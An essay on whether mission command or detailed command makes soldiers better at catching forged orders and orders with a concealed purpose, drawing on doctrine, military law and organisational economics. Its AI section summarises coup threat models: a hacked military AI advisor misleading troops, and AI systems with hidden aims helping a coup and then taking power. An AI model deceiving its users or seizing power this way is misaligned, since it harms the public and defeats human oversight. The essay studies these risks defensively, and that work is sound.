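# Mission command, detailed command and susceptibility to false orders

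## The two command philosophies and the problem of false orders

Mission command and detailed command are two ways for a military commander to direct subordinates. Under mission command, the commander states the aim and the reason for it and leaves the method to the subordinate's judgment. Under detailed command, the commander prescribes the actions, timings and methods and expects subordinates to carry them out as written. Armies usually compare the two by how quickly they let a force react and how well they let it fight. A less familiar comparison is how likely each makes a force to notice an order that serves someone else's purpose, including that of an AI system acting through human staff, and how easily each can be exploited. No published study appears to test this directly, so the evidence is all indirect.

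### One order in two forms

The U.S. Marine Corps, in *Creating Effective Command and Control*, a chapter of its manual *MCDP 6* (1996), divides a mission into the task and the reason for it. It gives the reason more weight, because events can make the task obsolete while the reason still holds. Take a company of about a hundred soldiers that has to guard a bridge while the rest of its brigade retreats. A brigade commander who works by mission command might write:

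> Keep enemy vehicles off the bridge until noon tomorrow, so that the rest of the brigade can get clear of the town behind you.

The same commander, working by detailed command, might write:

> At 0400 move two platoons to the west bank by the north road. By 0530 place machine guns at points A and B and mines at point C. Fire only on vehicles that pass the church. Report by radio every hour. At noon leave by the same road.

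The company could carry out the second order perfectly without knowing that anyone was retreating behind it. The commander can add the reason, but the soldiers don't need it to do what the order says. They do need it under the first order, because the captain has to choose the positions, the route and the moment to open fire, and she judges her options by that reason.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines the commander's intent as a concise expression of an operation's purpose and the military end state the commander wants. It lets subordinates keep acting sensibly when the plan has broken down and no new orders arrive. The Army's example is a letter Ulysses Grant sent to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's war resources, but expressly declined to lay down a plan of campaign.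 He did ask to see Sherman's plan, and Sherman sent it six days later in what armies would now call a backbrief.

### Where mission command came from

Mission command descends from a Prussian practice called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over Prussia at Jena in 1806 (its manual gives the date as 1809). The historian David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* follows the German scholar Stephan Leistenschneider in starting later, in December 1858, when Prince William, the new regent of Prussia, issued an order against superiors who intervened too early in their subordinates' work. The Prussian army committed itself to the principle in its field manual of 1888, and the word *Auftragstaktik* appeared in military journals in the following decade. Opponents, the "normal-tacticians", wanted uniform procedures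 that would bind everyone, because they thought a modern infantry attack was too complicated for each officer to improvise a part of it. The argument lasted until the drill regulations of 1906.

German officers tried to explain the idea abroad. Small Wars Journal quotes Captain Adolf von Schell, an exchange officer at Fort Benning in the 1930s, who told Americans that a German commander receives a mission and that how to carry it out "is his problem". Western armies adopted the practice in modified form only late in the twentieth century. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) dates the Army's preference for it to the 1980s.

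One anecdote from the Prussian period bears on false orders. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander, wrote of a staff officer who calmly carried out an order, only for a general to tell him that the king had given him his post so that he should "know when to disobey". Stahel stresses that this freedom stopped at the commander's intent, which officers had to obey at all costs. They could set aside the letter of an order to achieve its aim. By the Second World War some senior German officers were abusing this freedom. They pursued operations they preferred for their own reasons and used their broad orders "to destroy the enemy" as cover.

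### How armies mix the two

The U.S. Marine Corps describes mission command and detailed command as the theoretical extremes of a spectrum and says no commander relies entirely on either. It prefers mission command overall but accepts detailed command for some procedural or technical tasks. The U.S. Army varies the mixture within a single operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing because helicopters, artillery and infantry have to be coordinated. The ground fighting that follows needs much less detail. A river crossing needs tighter control than a pursuit. Commanders also consider how well trained their subordinates are, how much they trust them, and how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is.

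The mixture also changes with rank. The U.S. Marine Corps wants supervision to become more general at higher levels of command. In the German army of the Second World War, autonomy differed widely between ranks, according to research by the historian Marco Sigg that Stahel summarizes. In the three divisions Sigg studied, junior commanders seldom acted without consulting a superior. Better radios, and generals who led from the front, let senior officers direct them closely. A training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 percent and adherence at 95 percent. Generals at the higher, operational level, however, insisted on their autonomy, sometimes against the intent of their orders. Sigg's divisions were mostly fighting defensively on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so his findings may not apply to an army on the attack. Still, they make it hard to call even the German army of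 that war a "mission command army" without specifying the rank.

How a force would handle a false order depends partly on how closely the person who receives it is being controlled at that moment. A lieutenant in the landing phase of an air assault, for example, is working under something close to detailed command, whatever the army's official philosophy.

### Forged orders and orders with a concealed purpose

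A false order is one that only appears to come from the lawful command, or that does not serve that command's purposes. A foolish or even disastrous order is not false in this sense if the lawful commander wanted it for those purposes.

Suppose the captain at the bridge receives a message at 0600 to leave at once and move to the quarry five kilometres north. In the first case, the brigade commander never sent it. This is a forged order, meaning a false order that did not come from its stated issuer. Such orders have become easy to forge. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train for information warfare* (2024) quotes a U.S. Army instructor as saying that, on powerful hardware, 30 seconds to a minute of recorded speech is enough for an outstanding voice clone. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, include falsified orders from military leaders among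 the wartime uses of deepfakes. War Room, an online publication of the U.S. Army War College, raises the possibility of a hacked video call in which a fake commander gives instructions.

The captain can defend fairly well against all of these by contacting the brigade commander over an independent path, meaning one that does not run through the person or system that delivered the order. The real commander will deny having sent it.

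In the second case the brigade commander did send the order, but someone had fed the brigade's staff a false report of an enemy crossing near the quarry, or had tampered with the software that helps them draft orders. The staff drew up the move in good faith and the commander signed it. This is an order with a concealed purpose, which real officers pass on honestly although someone or something else set its aim.

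This kind is harder to catch because every signature and channel is genuine. When the captain calls, the commander confirms the order. Codes and call-backs can establish who sent a message, but here the sender is who he appears to be. The captain can still ask whether leaving the bridge makes sense while the brigade is in the town, but the staff may have sent her a new reason along with the new task, and that reason may also be false. To find out, she would need information that doesn't come through the brigade's staff, such as a report from a neighbouring unit that can see the quarry.

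A NATO exercise in late 2025 came close to this second case. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* reports that experienced military leaders ordered an attack on a fictional region based on a deepfake news report. The account comes from Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection and took part in the exercise, so it has an interest in the result. The leaders made the decision themselves, so in a real war every unit below them would have received an authentic order.

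Suspicion can also do harm. Commanders change their minds for good reasons, so a surprising order to abandon a bridge may be genuine. If the enemy has crossed upstream, a captain who spends twenty minutes checking the order may lose her company. Suspicion of a genuine order is a false alarm. A force that doubted every order would catch all the false ones, but it would be useless because every genuine order would cause a false alarm.

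### Noticing, querying, refusing and warning

Discussions of bad orders tend not to distinguish between four things a subordinate might do: notice that something is wrong, query the order by asking someone to confirm or explain it before acting, refuse to carry it out, and warn others that false orders are circulating.

Noticing a contradiction, querying the order, refusing it and warning others are separate steps, and an officer can take one without going on to the next. She may notice the contradiction but say nothing because the radio net is busy or the colonel dislikes questions. She may query the order, hear a confident answer and comply. If she refuses but tells nobody, a neighbouring company may obey the same message.

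A command philosophy may help with one step in catching a false order and hinder another. Under mission command, the captain knows the reason for her task, and comparing the order with it should help her notice a problem. As the U.S. Marine Corps describes it, mission command also depends on sideways coordination between units, which could use the same contacts to pass on a warning. But officers who work this way learn to act without asking. Stahel reports that the German army treated passivity or indecision as a more serious mistake than a wrong action. An officer with that training might adapt her plan to a strange order instead of making the query that would have exposed it.

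Detailed command, as the U.S. Marine Corps describes it, requires strict obedience, with information flowing up the chain and orders flowing down. Refusing an order or warning a neighbouring unit would therefore go against habit. But because the authority to decide sits at the top, officers have to ask about anything the plan does not cover, which might make queries more routine. These are inferences from how the two systems should work, and real units may behave differently.

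### Why AI makes the question current

Anyone who has seized a country by force has so far needed soldiers to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat this as one of the main checks on power, because people are sometimes reluctant to follow illegal or unethical orders. They argue that AI could remove this check. If autonomous weapons and robots replaced soldiers and obeyed one leader, that leader could stage a coup without persuading anyone. The plotters would not have to automate the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

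Forethought says that replacing soldiers would require AI far more capable than anything that existed at the time of writing and, for most versions of the plan, wide deployment of fully autonomous military systems. The other route is to keep the soldiers and mislead them. Forethought gives this route less space but illustrates it well in one scenario. Most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few senior officers, who alone have access to the most advanced hacking tools, break into it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already settled. The plotters then seize the key government buildings without serious opposition from the military.

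Davidson explains why this could work in Daniel Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly do what they expect other soldiers to do, because nobody wants to be on the losing side of a bloodbath. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have won, or gather the top generals and declare, without objection, that everyone present has agreed. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest supports the government, as long as those supporters do not know about one another.

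If that is right, warning others matters more in a coup than the other three steps. An officer who sees through the deception, refuses to take part and stays quiet has done roughly what the plotters need. Much of the deception in these scenarios is false news rather than false orders. But a coup needs some units to move and others to stay in barracks, and those instructions would reach them as orders from their usual superiors.

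The scenarios mostly centre on a human, but they include the possibility that AI systems with hidden aims of their own help with a coup and later take power themselves. The captain at the bridge would struggle to see the difference, because the order would come from the same brigade commander with the same signature.

### Why the evidence is indirect

In a direct test, researchers would send the same false orders, some forged and some with a concealed purpose, to similar units working under each philosophy. They would include surprising but genuine orders to count false alarms, and record how many officers noticed, queried or refused the false orders, and how many warned others. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from doctrine, theory, experiments on obedience and on teams, historical cases, surveys, and trials of AI in headquarters.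 For example, an experiment that counts refusals may reveal very little about whether people notice false orders if the participants could see from the start that the order was harmful.

Comparing whole armies doesn't solve the problem, since every army mixes the two philosophies. An article from NDU Press (2020) criticizes writers who equate *Auftragstaktik* with decentralization, which was an important part of the Prussian system but not the only thing that made it effective. A study that sorted units only by how many decisions they left to junior officers would make the same mistake. Historical cases come mostly from deceptions that somebody eventually discovered, because an order whose concealed purpose nobody ever questioned would be archived as genuine.

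## What doctrine gives a subordinate to check an order against

A subordinate can notice that an order is wrong only by comparing it with something she already knows. Military doctrine, the official guidance on how a force should operate, is the best record of what she ought to know. It covers what commanders should explain in advance, what an order should contain, whom a subordinate may question and when she may depart from her instructions. Doctrine is evidence of how armies want officers to act, which may differ from what officers do. The officers who wrote it were mainly worried about confusion and delay, so any protection it gives against false orders is a by-product.

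### The seven principles

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The others depend on competence and trust, because commanders won't delegate decisions to people whose judgment they doubt. Shared understanding means that commanders, staffs and neighbouring units have a common picture of the situation and the operation's purpose. The commander's intent states that purpose, and mission orders assign tasks without prescribing the method. Disciplined initiative is a duty to act within the intent when the orders no longer fit the situation. Risk acceptance means acting on incomplete information when waiting for certainty would be riskier.

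Of these principles, shared understanding, intent and mission orders give a subordinate knowledge to compare a strange order with, while trust, initiative and risk acceptance encourage her to carry it out. In large-scale combat, for instance, where units move between headquarters quickly and often, the U.S. Army tells commanders to assume a basic level of trust in the competence of teams they have just met. This is sensible advice about competence, but a lieutenant whose platoon joined an unfamiliar headquarters last night would probably extend the same trust to the first order she gets from it.

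The Army also wants people at every level to question information, and to share ideas that contradict the opinions of higher ranks, "without fear of reproach". Nothing else in its doctrine permits questioning more clearly. But the passage is about working out a plan together, and a subordinate who receives a finished order may not feel that it applies.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (MCDP 6) compares the two philosophies by how they deal with uncertainty. Detailed command aims to remove it by gathering and processing more information at the top, while mission command aims to reduce how much certainty anyone needs before acting. The manual dates from 1996, but the Marine Corps still lists it as current.

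This difference could affect how officers respond to false orders, though the manual does not discuss this. An officer used to acting on partial information will be less surprised by a sparse or puzzling order than one who always gets full instructions. But the U.S. Marine Corps associates detailed command with an authoritarian leadership style, which it says often leaves subordinates highly dependent on their leader. People who seldom make decisions get little practice at judging whether an order makes sense.

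### What the lieutenant knows before the order arrives

A lieutenant leads a platoon of about thirty soldiers, a captain leads a company of three or four platoons, and several companies make up a battalion. The U.S. Army wants each commander's intent to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, and to be easy for soldiers two levels down to remember and understand. A lieutenant should therefore know what both her captain and the battalion commander want. Commanders should write the intent themselves and, when they can, deliver it face to face so that subordinates can clear up doubts immediately.

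An order is largely staff work, apart from the statement of the commander's intent. The Army quotes Field Marshal William Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, who recalled that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name but that he had drafted only the paragraph stating his intention.

If a lieutenant heard the battalion commander explain on Monday what the week's training was for, she can check a strange order on Wednesday against his explanation. A statement of intent that arrives with the order is much less useful, because anyone who falsified the order could also have falsified the intent.

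However, the lieutenant knows her commanders' intent only up to battalion, two levels above her. If someone forges an order from the battalion to her company, it may well conflict with that intent. But if a false aim enters at brigade, one level higher, and the battalion commander adopts it in good faith and explains it to his officers in person, everything she can see is consistent.

Other armies give their officers much the same material. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine from 2024, which treats the commander's intent as a precondition for mission command. The Australian definition of intent covers method as well as purpose and end state, so an Australian lieutenant has slightly more to compare an order with. In the German armed forces, an order should describe both the task and its aim whenever possible.

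A subordinate can also check an order's layout, and here detailed command may have an advantage. Every standard order in the U.S. Army has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies, transport and medical care), and command and signal. A mission order uses the same layout but should be short, leaving out standing procedures and anything the force already takes for granted. A detailed order has many more routes, timings and quantities, any of which could be wrong in a way that somebody in the company would spot.

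Mission command also makes a message from an unexpected headquarters or in an unexpected form less suspicious. In Australian doctrine, according to Hepworth and colleagues, the function of a mission-style order matters more than its form and style. The U.S. Marine Corps cares less about which channel information follows than about whether it reaches the right person, and it lets urgent information skip levels of command. This flexibility is good practice when the enemy is cutting cables and jamming radios.

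### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

Armies routinely check whether subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation brief, subordinates tell the commander what he wants them to do and why, usually before they leave the meeting where he gave the order. After making their own plans, they return to explain how they will carry it out. Both briefings are often called backbriefs.

In the Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a page of training material, a commanding officer says the confirmation brief lets him and his staff find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between his plan and those of his subordinates. It also shows him whether his subordinates understand how their missions relate to one another.

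A backbrief to the commander in person would probably expose a forged order, because he would hear a plan for something he had never ordered. If an order that would normally involve a backbrief comes without one, that alone is a reason to call. The check is weaker if the lieutenant briefs a staff officer or types her plan into the system that sent the order, because she is then checking the order through the channel it came by.

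The backbrief gives much less protection against an order with a concealed purpose. The commander hears the plan he expects and approves it. He is checking whether his subordinates have understood him, and the procedure doesn't prompt them to question where his own aim came from. It may still help by accident if several company commanders brief at the same meeting, because each hears the others' tasks. A captain ordered to take a broadcasting building may hear that a colleague is to block the road to parliament, and so may suspect a coup.

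Commanders who use detailed command can also hold confirmation briefs. The subordinate then mostly reads back times and places. This would let the commander recognize an order he had not issued, but it would tell the subordinate little about the order's purpose.

### Departing from an order

The U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow their orders until they realize that the orders no longer suit the situation, for example because the enemy has done something unforeseen, a new threat has appeared, or a better opportunity has come up. Before acting on her own, a subordinate should consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether her action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, she should tell her commander first. If she can't reach him, or the opportunity won't last, she must depart from her orders. If she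 is unsure whether to call him or seize a fleeting opportunity, she should act, provided she stays within the intent.

All of these reasons concern a change in the situation, and none covers an order that was false from the start. A lieutenant could still use the rule to hold back, by arguing that the task works against an intent she already knew. But that would go against the spirit of the passage, which the Army introduces by citing its 1941 regulations, under which inaction deserves more severe censure than an error of judgment.

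The same manual includes a practice that could expose a forged order. As far as possible, subordinates report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander forbids it. This sends a message upwards before anything irreversible happens. But silence counts as permission, so if the commander is asleep or swamped with messages, or if the report goes to whoever sent the false order, the lieutenant will hear nothing and carry on.

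Elsewhere, the U.S. Army says subordinates should immediately report information so unexpected and important that no commander would have thought to ask for it. If they are unsure whether something qualifies, they should report it. Evidence that false orders are circulating would surely count, although the Army doesn't give that example, so an officer could rely on this passage to warn her superiors.

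Neighbouring units can also help a subordinate check an order. The Army encourages "crosstalk", in which subordinate commanders exchange information and settle matters among themselves, and illustrates it with an example from the Gulf War. On 17 January 1991, VII Corps headquarters reported by radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border and were fighting Egyptian troops. Two colonels acted without waiting for the corps commander to decide. Within seconds Johnnie Hitt, who had been listening in, announced that he had alerted two battalions of attack helicopters. Don Holder had already told one of his squadrons to send a unit forward to find the enemy.

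The Army presents this as a success of training and trust. A radio net like that would be a good defence against a false order, because several officers who knew their own tasks would hear the order and any of them could object. But both colonels moved forces because of a single report, and they would presumably have reacted just as fast to a planted one.

Losing all contact might affect units differently under the two philosophies. Both the Army and the U.S. Marine Corps say that mission command is less vulnerable to disrupted communications. A cut-off platoon that knows its purpose can carry on without instructions, so it has less reason to accept the next order it hears on the radio, regardless of who sent it, than a platoon that depends on frequent orders.

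### A company at the broadcasting building

Suppose the captain of an infantry company in barracks near a capital city receives an order at three in the morning to occupy the national broadcasting building as part of an exercise. He believes it and passes it to a lieutenant, whose platoon will take the entrance and the control room. In fact, someone above the battalion wants to use the building to announce that the government has fallen.

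Under mission command, the captain tells her that the company is rehearsing how to protect broadcasting in a national emergency. She is to keep the building safe and the station on the air until eight, and the captain leaves the method to her. To make a plan, she has to think about what protecting a broadcaster involves. She would let the morning news staff in, for example, since the station can't stay on the air without them. If the captain then passes on an instruction that nobody may enter and nothing may be broadcast, it will contradict her plan.

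Under detailed command, the order gives the time the trucks leave, the squad for each door, the room in which to hold the night staff, and a list of people to admit. The word "exercise" appears at the top without explanation. The subordinate can do everything in the order without thinking about broadcasting. She can still compare each line with what normally happens. She can check the company's training calendar, look at the ammunition the storeman is handing out, and see whether any umpires or safety staff have turned up.

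| What she can compare | Under mission command | Under detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | She plans from it, so instructions that work against it get in her way | Often only a label, and nothing in her task depends on it |
| Higher intent | The captain's and the battalion commander's, ideally heard in person on an earlier day | She can do the task without it, so nobody has to tell her |
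| Neighbouring units' tasks | She coordinates with them directly and learns some of their tasks | She knows only what touches her own route and timings |
| Format | A short order with few entries to get wrong | A long order with many entries that could clash with the battalion's usual practice |
| Timings | A start and an end | A full schedule to hold against transport bookings and the calendar |
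| Routine | Departures are common, so they prove little | Departures stand out, even to a clerk |

Detailed command does better in this comparison than its reputation suggests. But checking an order's format, timings and routine mainly exposes outsiders who don't know how the battalion works. An officer on the staff, or software that drafts the staff's orders, already has the right templates and calendar. Checking an order against purpose and higher intent can expose an insider too, because a well-formatted order can still make no sense. A nuclear launch crew is the extreme case of relying on form, since it checks codes and procedure and very little else.

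Under either philosophy, the lieutenant can't see whether the exercise exists outside her own chain of command, who first proposed it, or what other companies are doing across the city. A U.S. Marine Corps manual warns that people who get information second-hand lose their sense of how reliable it is, especially when it is presented impressively. It recommends that commanders send out trusted observers, a technique it calls the "directed telescope", partly to check what reaches them through regular channels. The manual has no equivalent technique for subordinates who want to check what they receive from above.

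She could improvise an independent check by asking the broadcaster's night manager, who doesn't get his information from the brigade, whether he was expecting soldiers. His surprise would not prove the order false, because armies do hold exercises without notice, but it would be a good reason to keep the platoon outside while the captain makes some calls. If this really is an exercise, the company loses only a quarter of an hour, whereas a delay at a bridge with the enemy closing in could get people killed.

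### The duty to refuse unlawful orders

American soldiers have to obey lawful orders, but obeying an unlawful order is no defence if the soldier knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The U.S. Court of Military Appeals applied that standard in 1973 when it upheld the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had been following orders when he killed Vietnamese civilians at My Lai.

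Under the U.S. Manual for Courts-Martial, a subordinate who disobeys an order to perform a military duty also does so at her own risk, because a court may infer that the order is lawful. The inference doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

Under German law, an instruction counts as an order only if it comes from someone whom the regulations define as the soldier's superior. If it comes from anyone else, the soldier has no duty to obey and is responsible for what happens if he does. This gives soldiers a legal reason to check who is giving an instruction, which is useful against forgeries. They may decline an order that obviously has no official purpose, violates their own dignity or makes unconscionable demands of them. They must refuse one that would involve a crime or a breach of international law, or that violates other people's dignity. A soldier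 who carries out a criminal order is guilty only if it was obvious to him that the order was criminal, and he doesn't have to investigate fully whether an order is legitimate.

The lieutenant at the broadcasting building would get little help from either system. Soldiers often enter buildings during exercises, and doing so is not obviously a crime. The legal test is what the order tells her to do, but this order is dangerous because of its purpose, which she can't see. The German exception for orders without an official purpose comes closest to covering her case, but an exercise is an official purpose, and the law doesn't require her to find out whether this one is real. Her duty to refuse would become clear later, when somebody told her platoon to lock up an editor or shoot at a crowd. By then the platoon would be holding the building, and other units might have concluded that the coup was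 succeeding.

A more modest German rule might do more good. If a soldier receives an order that conflicts with an earlier one, he must tell the superior who gave the second order about the first. If that superior insists, the soldier obeys the second order and informs the superior who gave the first as soon as he can. The soldier doesn't have to judge whether anything is illegal, and nobody can accuse him of disobedience. But he has still queried the new order and told an officer who did not handle it. This only works if the false order conflicts with a genuine one.

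### Do armies practise what they preach?

All of this assumes that officers work the way their manuals describe, and many officers say they don't. Before the 2019 manual came out, General Stephen Townsend, who led the U.S. Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". According to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead. The Army rewrote the doctrine and acknowledged in the new edition that the previous one had used "mission command" for several things and, in practice, often just as a new name for command and control.

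A review in War Room casts doubt on whether rewriting a manual is enough. It covered 52 research papers on mission command by students at the U.S. Army War College, a school for senior officers, who identified overly bureaucratic procedures in garrison as one obstacle. Officers who choose to write about mission command may be unusually dissatisfied with it, so the papers don't show how common the problem is. The complaint does extend beyond the United States. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sjøgren and Nilsson, who found that most Western militaries claim to follow the principles of mission command but differ considerably in how they implement them.

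In his work on junior German commanders, Marco Sigg makes a similar case about the army most famous for the practice. The U.S. Army also rejects the idea that German officers won their early victories with hardly any control from above, and describes the advance through the Ardennes in May 1940. Long columns of vehicles had to share a few narrow roads, and some commanders who disliked their assigned routes failed to keep proper march discipline. On the second day, General von Kleist blamed the resulting problems mainly on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if things got worse. Once the troops reached the Meuse, which they had to cross as quickly as possible, their superiors again expected them to show initiative.

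Defenders of mission command can reasonably answer that this was consistent with the doctrine. A traffic plan for thousands of vehicles leaves little room for personal judgment, and the doctrine allows tight control in such operations. A researcher who finds a platoon under close control therefore has to find out what the platoon was doing before concluding that the army has abandoned mission command.

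The answer is weaker against complaints about garrison life, because routine training and paperwork don't need the precision of an armoured column. The U.S. Army wants mission command in garrison too, so that soldiers already have the habit when they go to war. Garrison practice matters in the broadcasting building example because a coup would begin with troops in their home barracks. If the critics are right, the lieutenant in that example works under something close to detailed command most of the time, and may never have heard the battalion commander explain an intent.

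A subordinate ordered to take part in an exercise could check whether the usual paperwork exists. A genuine exercise normally generates transport bookings, ammunition requests and safety forms, and a clerk might notice if they were missing. This check would help against a forged order, but not if the brigade staff also believed the exercise was real, because they would have filed the paperwork as usual.

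## Theory: which philosophy should be easier to exploit

Army manuals list what a subordinate can check an order against, but they don't cover whether she has any reason to check, or what an attacker would do once he knew her habits. Economists and computer scientists have studied versions of both problems, but not for false orders in an army, so applying their results takes some inference. Military writers have also made their own arguments, and nearly every argument for one philosophy has a decent reply.

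### Testing an order against events

The case for mission command begins with the stated purpose, which an officer can compare with what is happening. If the captain at the bridge can see the brigade's trucks still queuing in the town at 0600, a forged message can't change what she sees. Any new reason the attacker sent her would have to fit what she sees over the next few hours, whereas under detailed command he would only need to send a new time and place.

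The test gets weaker as a battle goes on. Trent Lythgoe, a U.S. Army officer, argues in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (2020) that commanders base their intent on a forecast of the fighting, and that the forecast soon goes wrong. Unless commanders and subordinates keep updating their shared understanding, they stop acting on the same idea of the operation. A captain who last heard the intent two days ago will find that many genuine orders conflict with it. She will either raise many false alarms or learn to assume that the situation has changed, which is what an attacker would want her to assume.

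### Who has a reason to look

A subordinate also needs some incentive to inform herself. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled a superior and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects. At first, neither knows what the projects are worth. By making an effort, the superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A higher probability takes more effort.

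The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth *b* to him. Their interests partly overlap, so she can expect α*B* if his favourite goes ahead, and he can expect β*b* if hers does, where α and β lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the superior keeps the right to decide. When she is informed, she picks her own favourite. When only he is informed, she approves his proposal, because a guess of her own might turn out worse. Before the cost of effort, they can expect:

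- Superior: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*
- Subordinate: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb*

When she keeps the decision, his research affects the outcome only if she has learned nothing, so a small increase in *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. If she delegates the decision, he chooses whenever he is informed, and the same increase is worth (1 − β*E*)*b*. This is more unless their interests coincide, so he puts more effort into research. Her own reward for research drops from (1 − α*e*)*B* to (1 − *e*)*B*, so she does less of it.

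In an invented example, *B* and *b* are 1, α and β are one half, and the effort of becoming informed with probability *x* reduces that person's payoff by 0.75*x*². If the superior decides, she is informed 57% of the time and the subordinate 29%. If she delegates, these figures are reversed. The chance that at least one of them is informed is 69% in both cases.

Whether that exchange helps against false orders depends on where the false aim enters. Under mission command, a captain who receives a forged order directly is better informed and so would be more likely to catch it. An order with a concealed purpose enters at headquarters, where the commander would be less likely to catch it because delegation has left him or her less informed, though the captain might still do so when it arrives.

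In practice, mission command stops short of full delegation. Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop him later at some loss. This is close to the U.S. Army's practice of reporting an intended action and then taking it unless the commander objects. The arrangement falls between central control and full delegation in both the initiative it encourages and the control the superior gives up.

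The model has an obvious gap as a guide to false orders, because its subordinate learns which project is best, whereas the captain needs to know whether an instruction is genuine. She can't find out who wrote the message by studying the ground around the bridge. But she may learn that the quarry is a pointless place to send a company, and that could be enough to make her call to check.

### One false aim and many loyal planners

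An attacker who plants a false intent at brigade level has to invent very little. The battalion commanders turn it into plans, their captains add positions and timings, and the lieutenants choose the routes. He doesn't need to know the roads or the strength of each platoon, because loyal officers supply those details, probably better than he could. They even correct his mistakes, so if he names a bridge that collapsed last week, somebody will find a ford.

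Defenders of mission command can answer that every officer who works out part of the plan has to think about the plan's purpose, so any of them might notice if it makes no sense. That seems right for a clumsy false aim. But if the aim is plausible and chosen to match what the officers already expect, they would help carry it out.

Mission command also makes odd behaviour look normal. At Sedan in May 1940, the German general Friedrich Kirchner pushed his 1st Panzer Division further across the Meuse during the night without orders, while the French were holding up the divisions on either side. By morning he held a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. Lythgoe considers the advance entirely within the intent of Kirchner's superior, Heinz Guderian, who hurried tanks across the river in time to meet the French counterattack. But a neighbouring commander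 couldn't have told from the movement alone whether Kirchner was using his initiative or obeying a false order to expose his division.

Silence is just as ambiguous, since a unit that hasn't reported for six hours may be busy. In 1956 the Israeli army's brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and the commander's intent, and by Lythgoe's account they failed to support each other and often fired on their own side. Brigades so out of touch with their neighbours could hardly have warned them about a false order. In 1967 higher commanders coordinated the brigades more closely, with much better results.

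Lythgoe's remedy is regular reporting, which lets the commander update his picture and bring units back into line. He complains that junior leaders often regard it as micromanagement. A routine report would expose a forged order quickly, but only after the unit had begun to act on it. A brigade commander who reads that the company has left the bridge will know that he never sent it away.

Trust may be a bigger problem than silence. An officer whose commander has issued two hundred sensible orders has little reason to query the next one, so an attacker would gain more by forging a good commander's signature than a bad one's. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the U.S. Army War College, relays a similar argument, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay more attention to systems that often fail.

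On the other hand, a captain who trusts her commander not to take questions as an insult will ask more of them. Aghion and Tirole's model gives some support to both views. A subordinate whom the superior can overrule will share what he knows only if β is greater than *e*, meaning that he expects more from a well-informed superior than from the chance of getting his own way. If he distrusts her, he keeps quiet. A subordinate with the right to decide has nothing to fear from telling her. But if reporting takes effort and he already knows what he wants to do, he may not bother, which resembles the silent unit under mission command.

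### Routine and close contact

Detailed command makes a strange order easier to notice because most orders resemble earlier ones. Anomaly detection software uses the same principle in computer security, flagging whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that an attacker can defeat this method by gradually training the system to treat his activities as ordinary. Similarly, someone with access to a battalion's orders could send a company into the capital for a night exercise on four Tuesdays in a row, so that a fifth would seem routine. This takes patience, and each rehearsal gives somebody another chance to ask what it is for.

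Close contact should help too. A lieutenant who speaks to her captain every hour can mention a puzzling order in the next call without seeming suspicious or wasting anyone's time. Under mission command, she might not talk to him until evening. The hourly call would expose most forged orders unless the attacker also controls the radio net.

It does much less against an order with a concealed purpose, because the captain can confirm only what he himself has been told. Detailed command may even make such an order easier to plant at the top. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has too many decisions to make has little time to learn about each, and ends up approving proposals she would have rejected if she had known more, which gives real authority to whoever wrote them.

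In a brigade run by detailed command, the staff write dozens of routes and timings, perhaps with software, and the commander can't study them all. If someone hides a false purpose in the combination of small movements, the commander will sign the orders. Under mission command, he sets only the intent, so he has much less to read and is more likely to notice if somebody has changed it.

Urgency makes the problem worse under either philosophy. In the same model, the less time there is before a decision loses its value, the less the superior investigates, and if she thinks the subordinate's interests are close enough to her own, she approves without checking. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a draft ten minutes before the deadline. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a late proposal might be a sign that the subordinate has something to hide, in which case the superior should examine it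 more closely. They don't formalize this, but it would be a sensible rule for a headquarters with time to spare, though it would raise too many false alarms in combat, where nearly everything is late.

### Fragments of a plan

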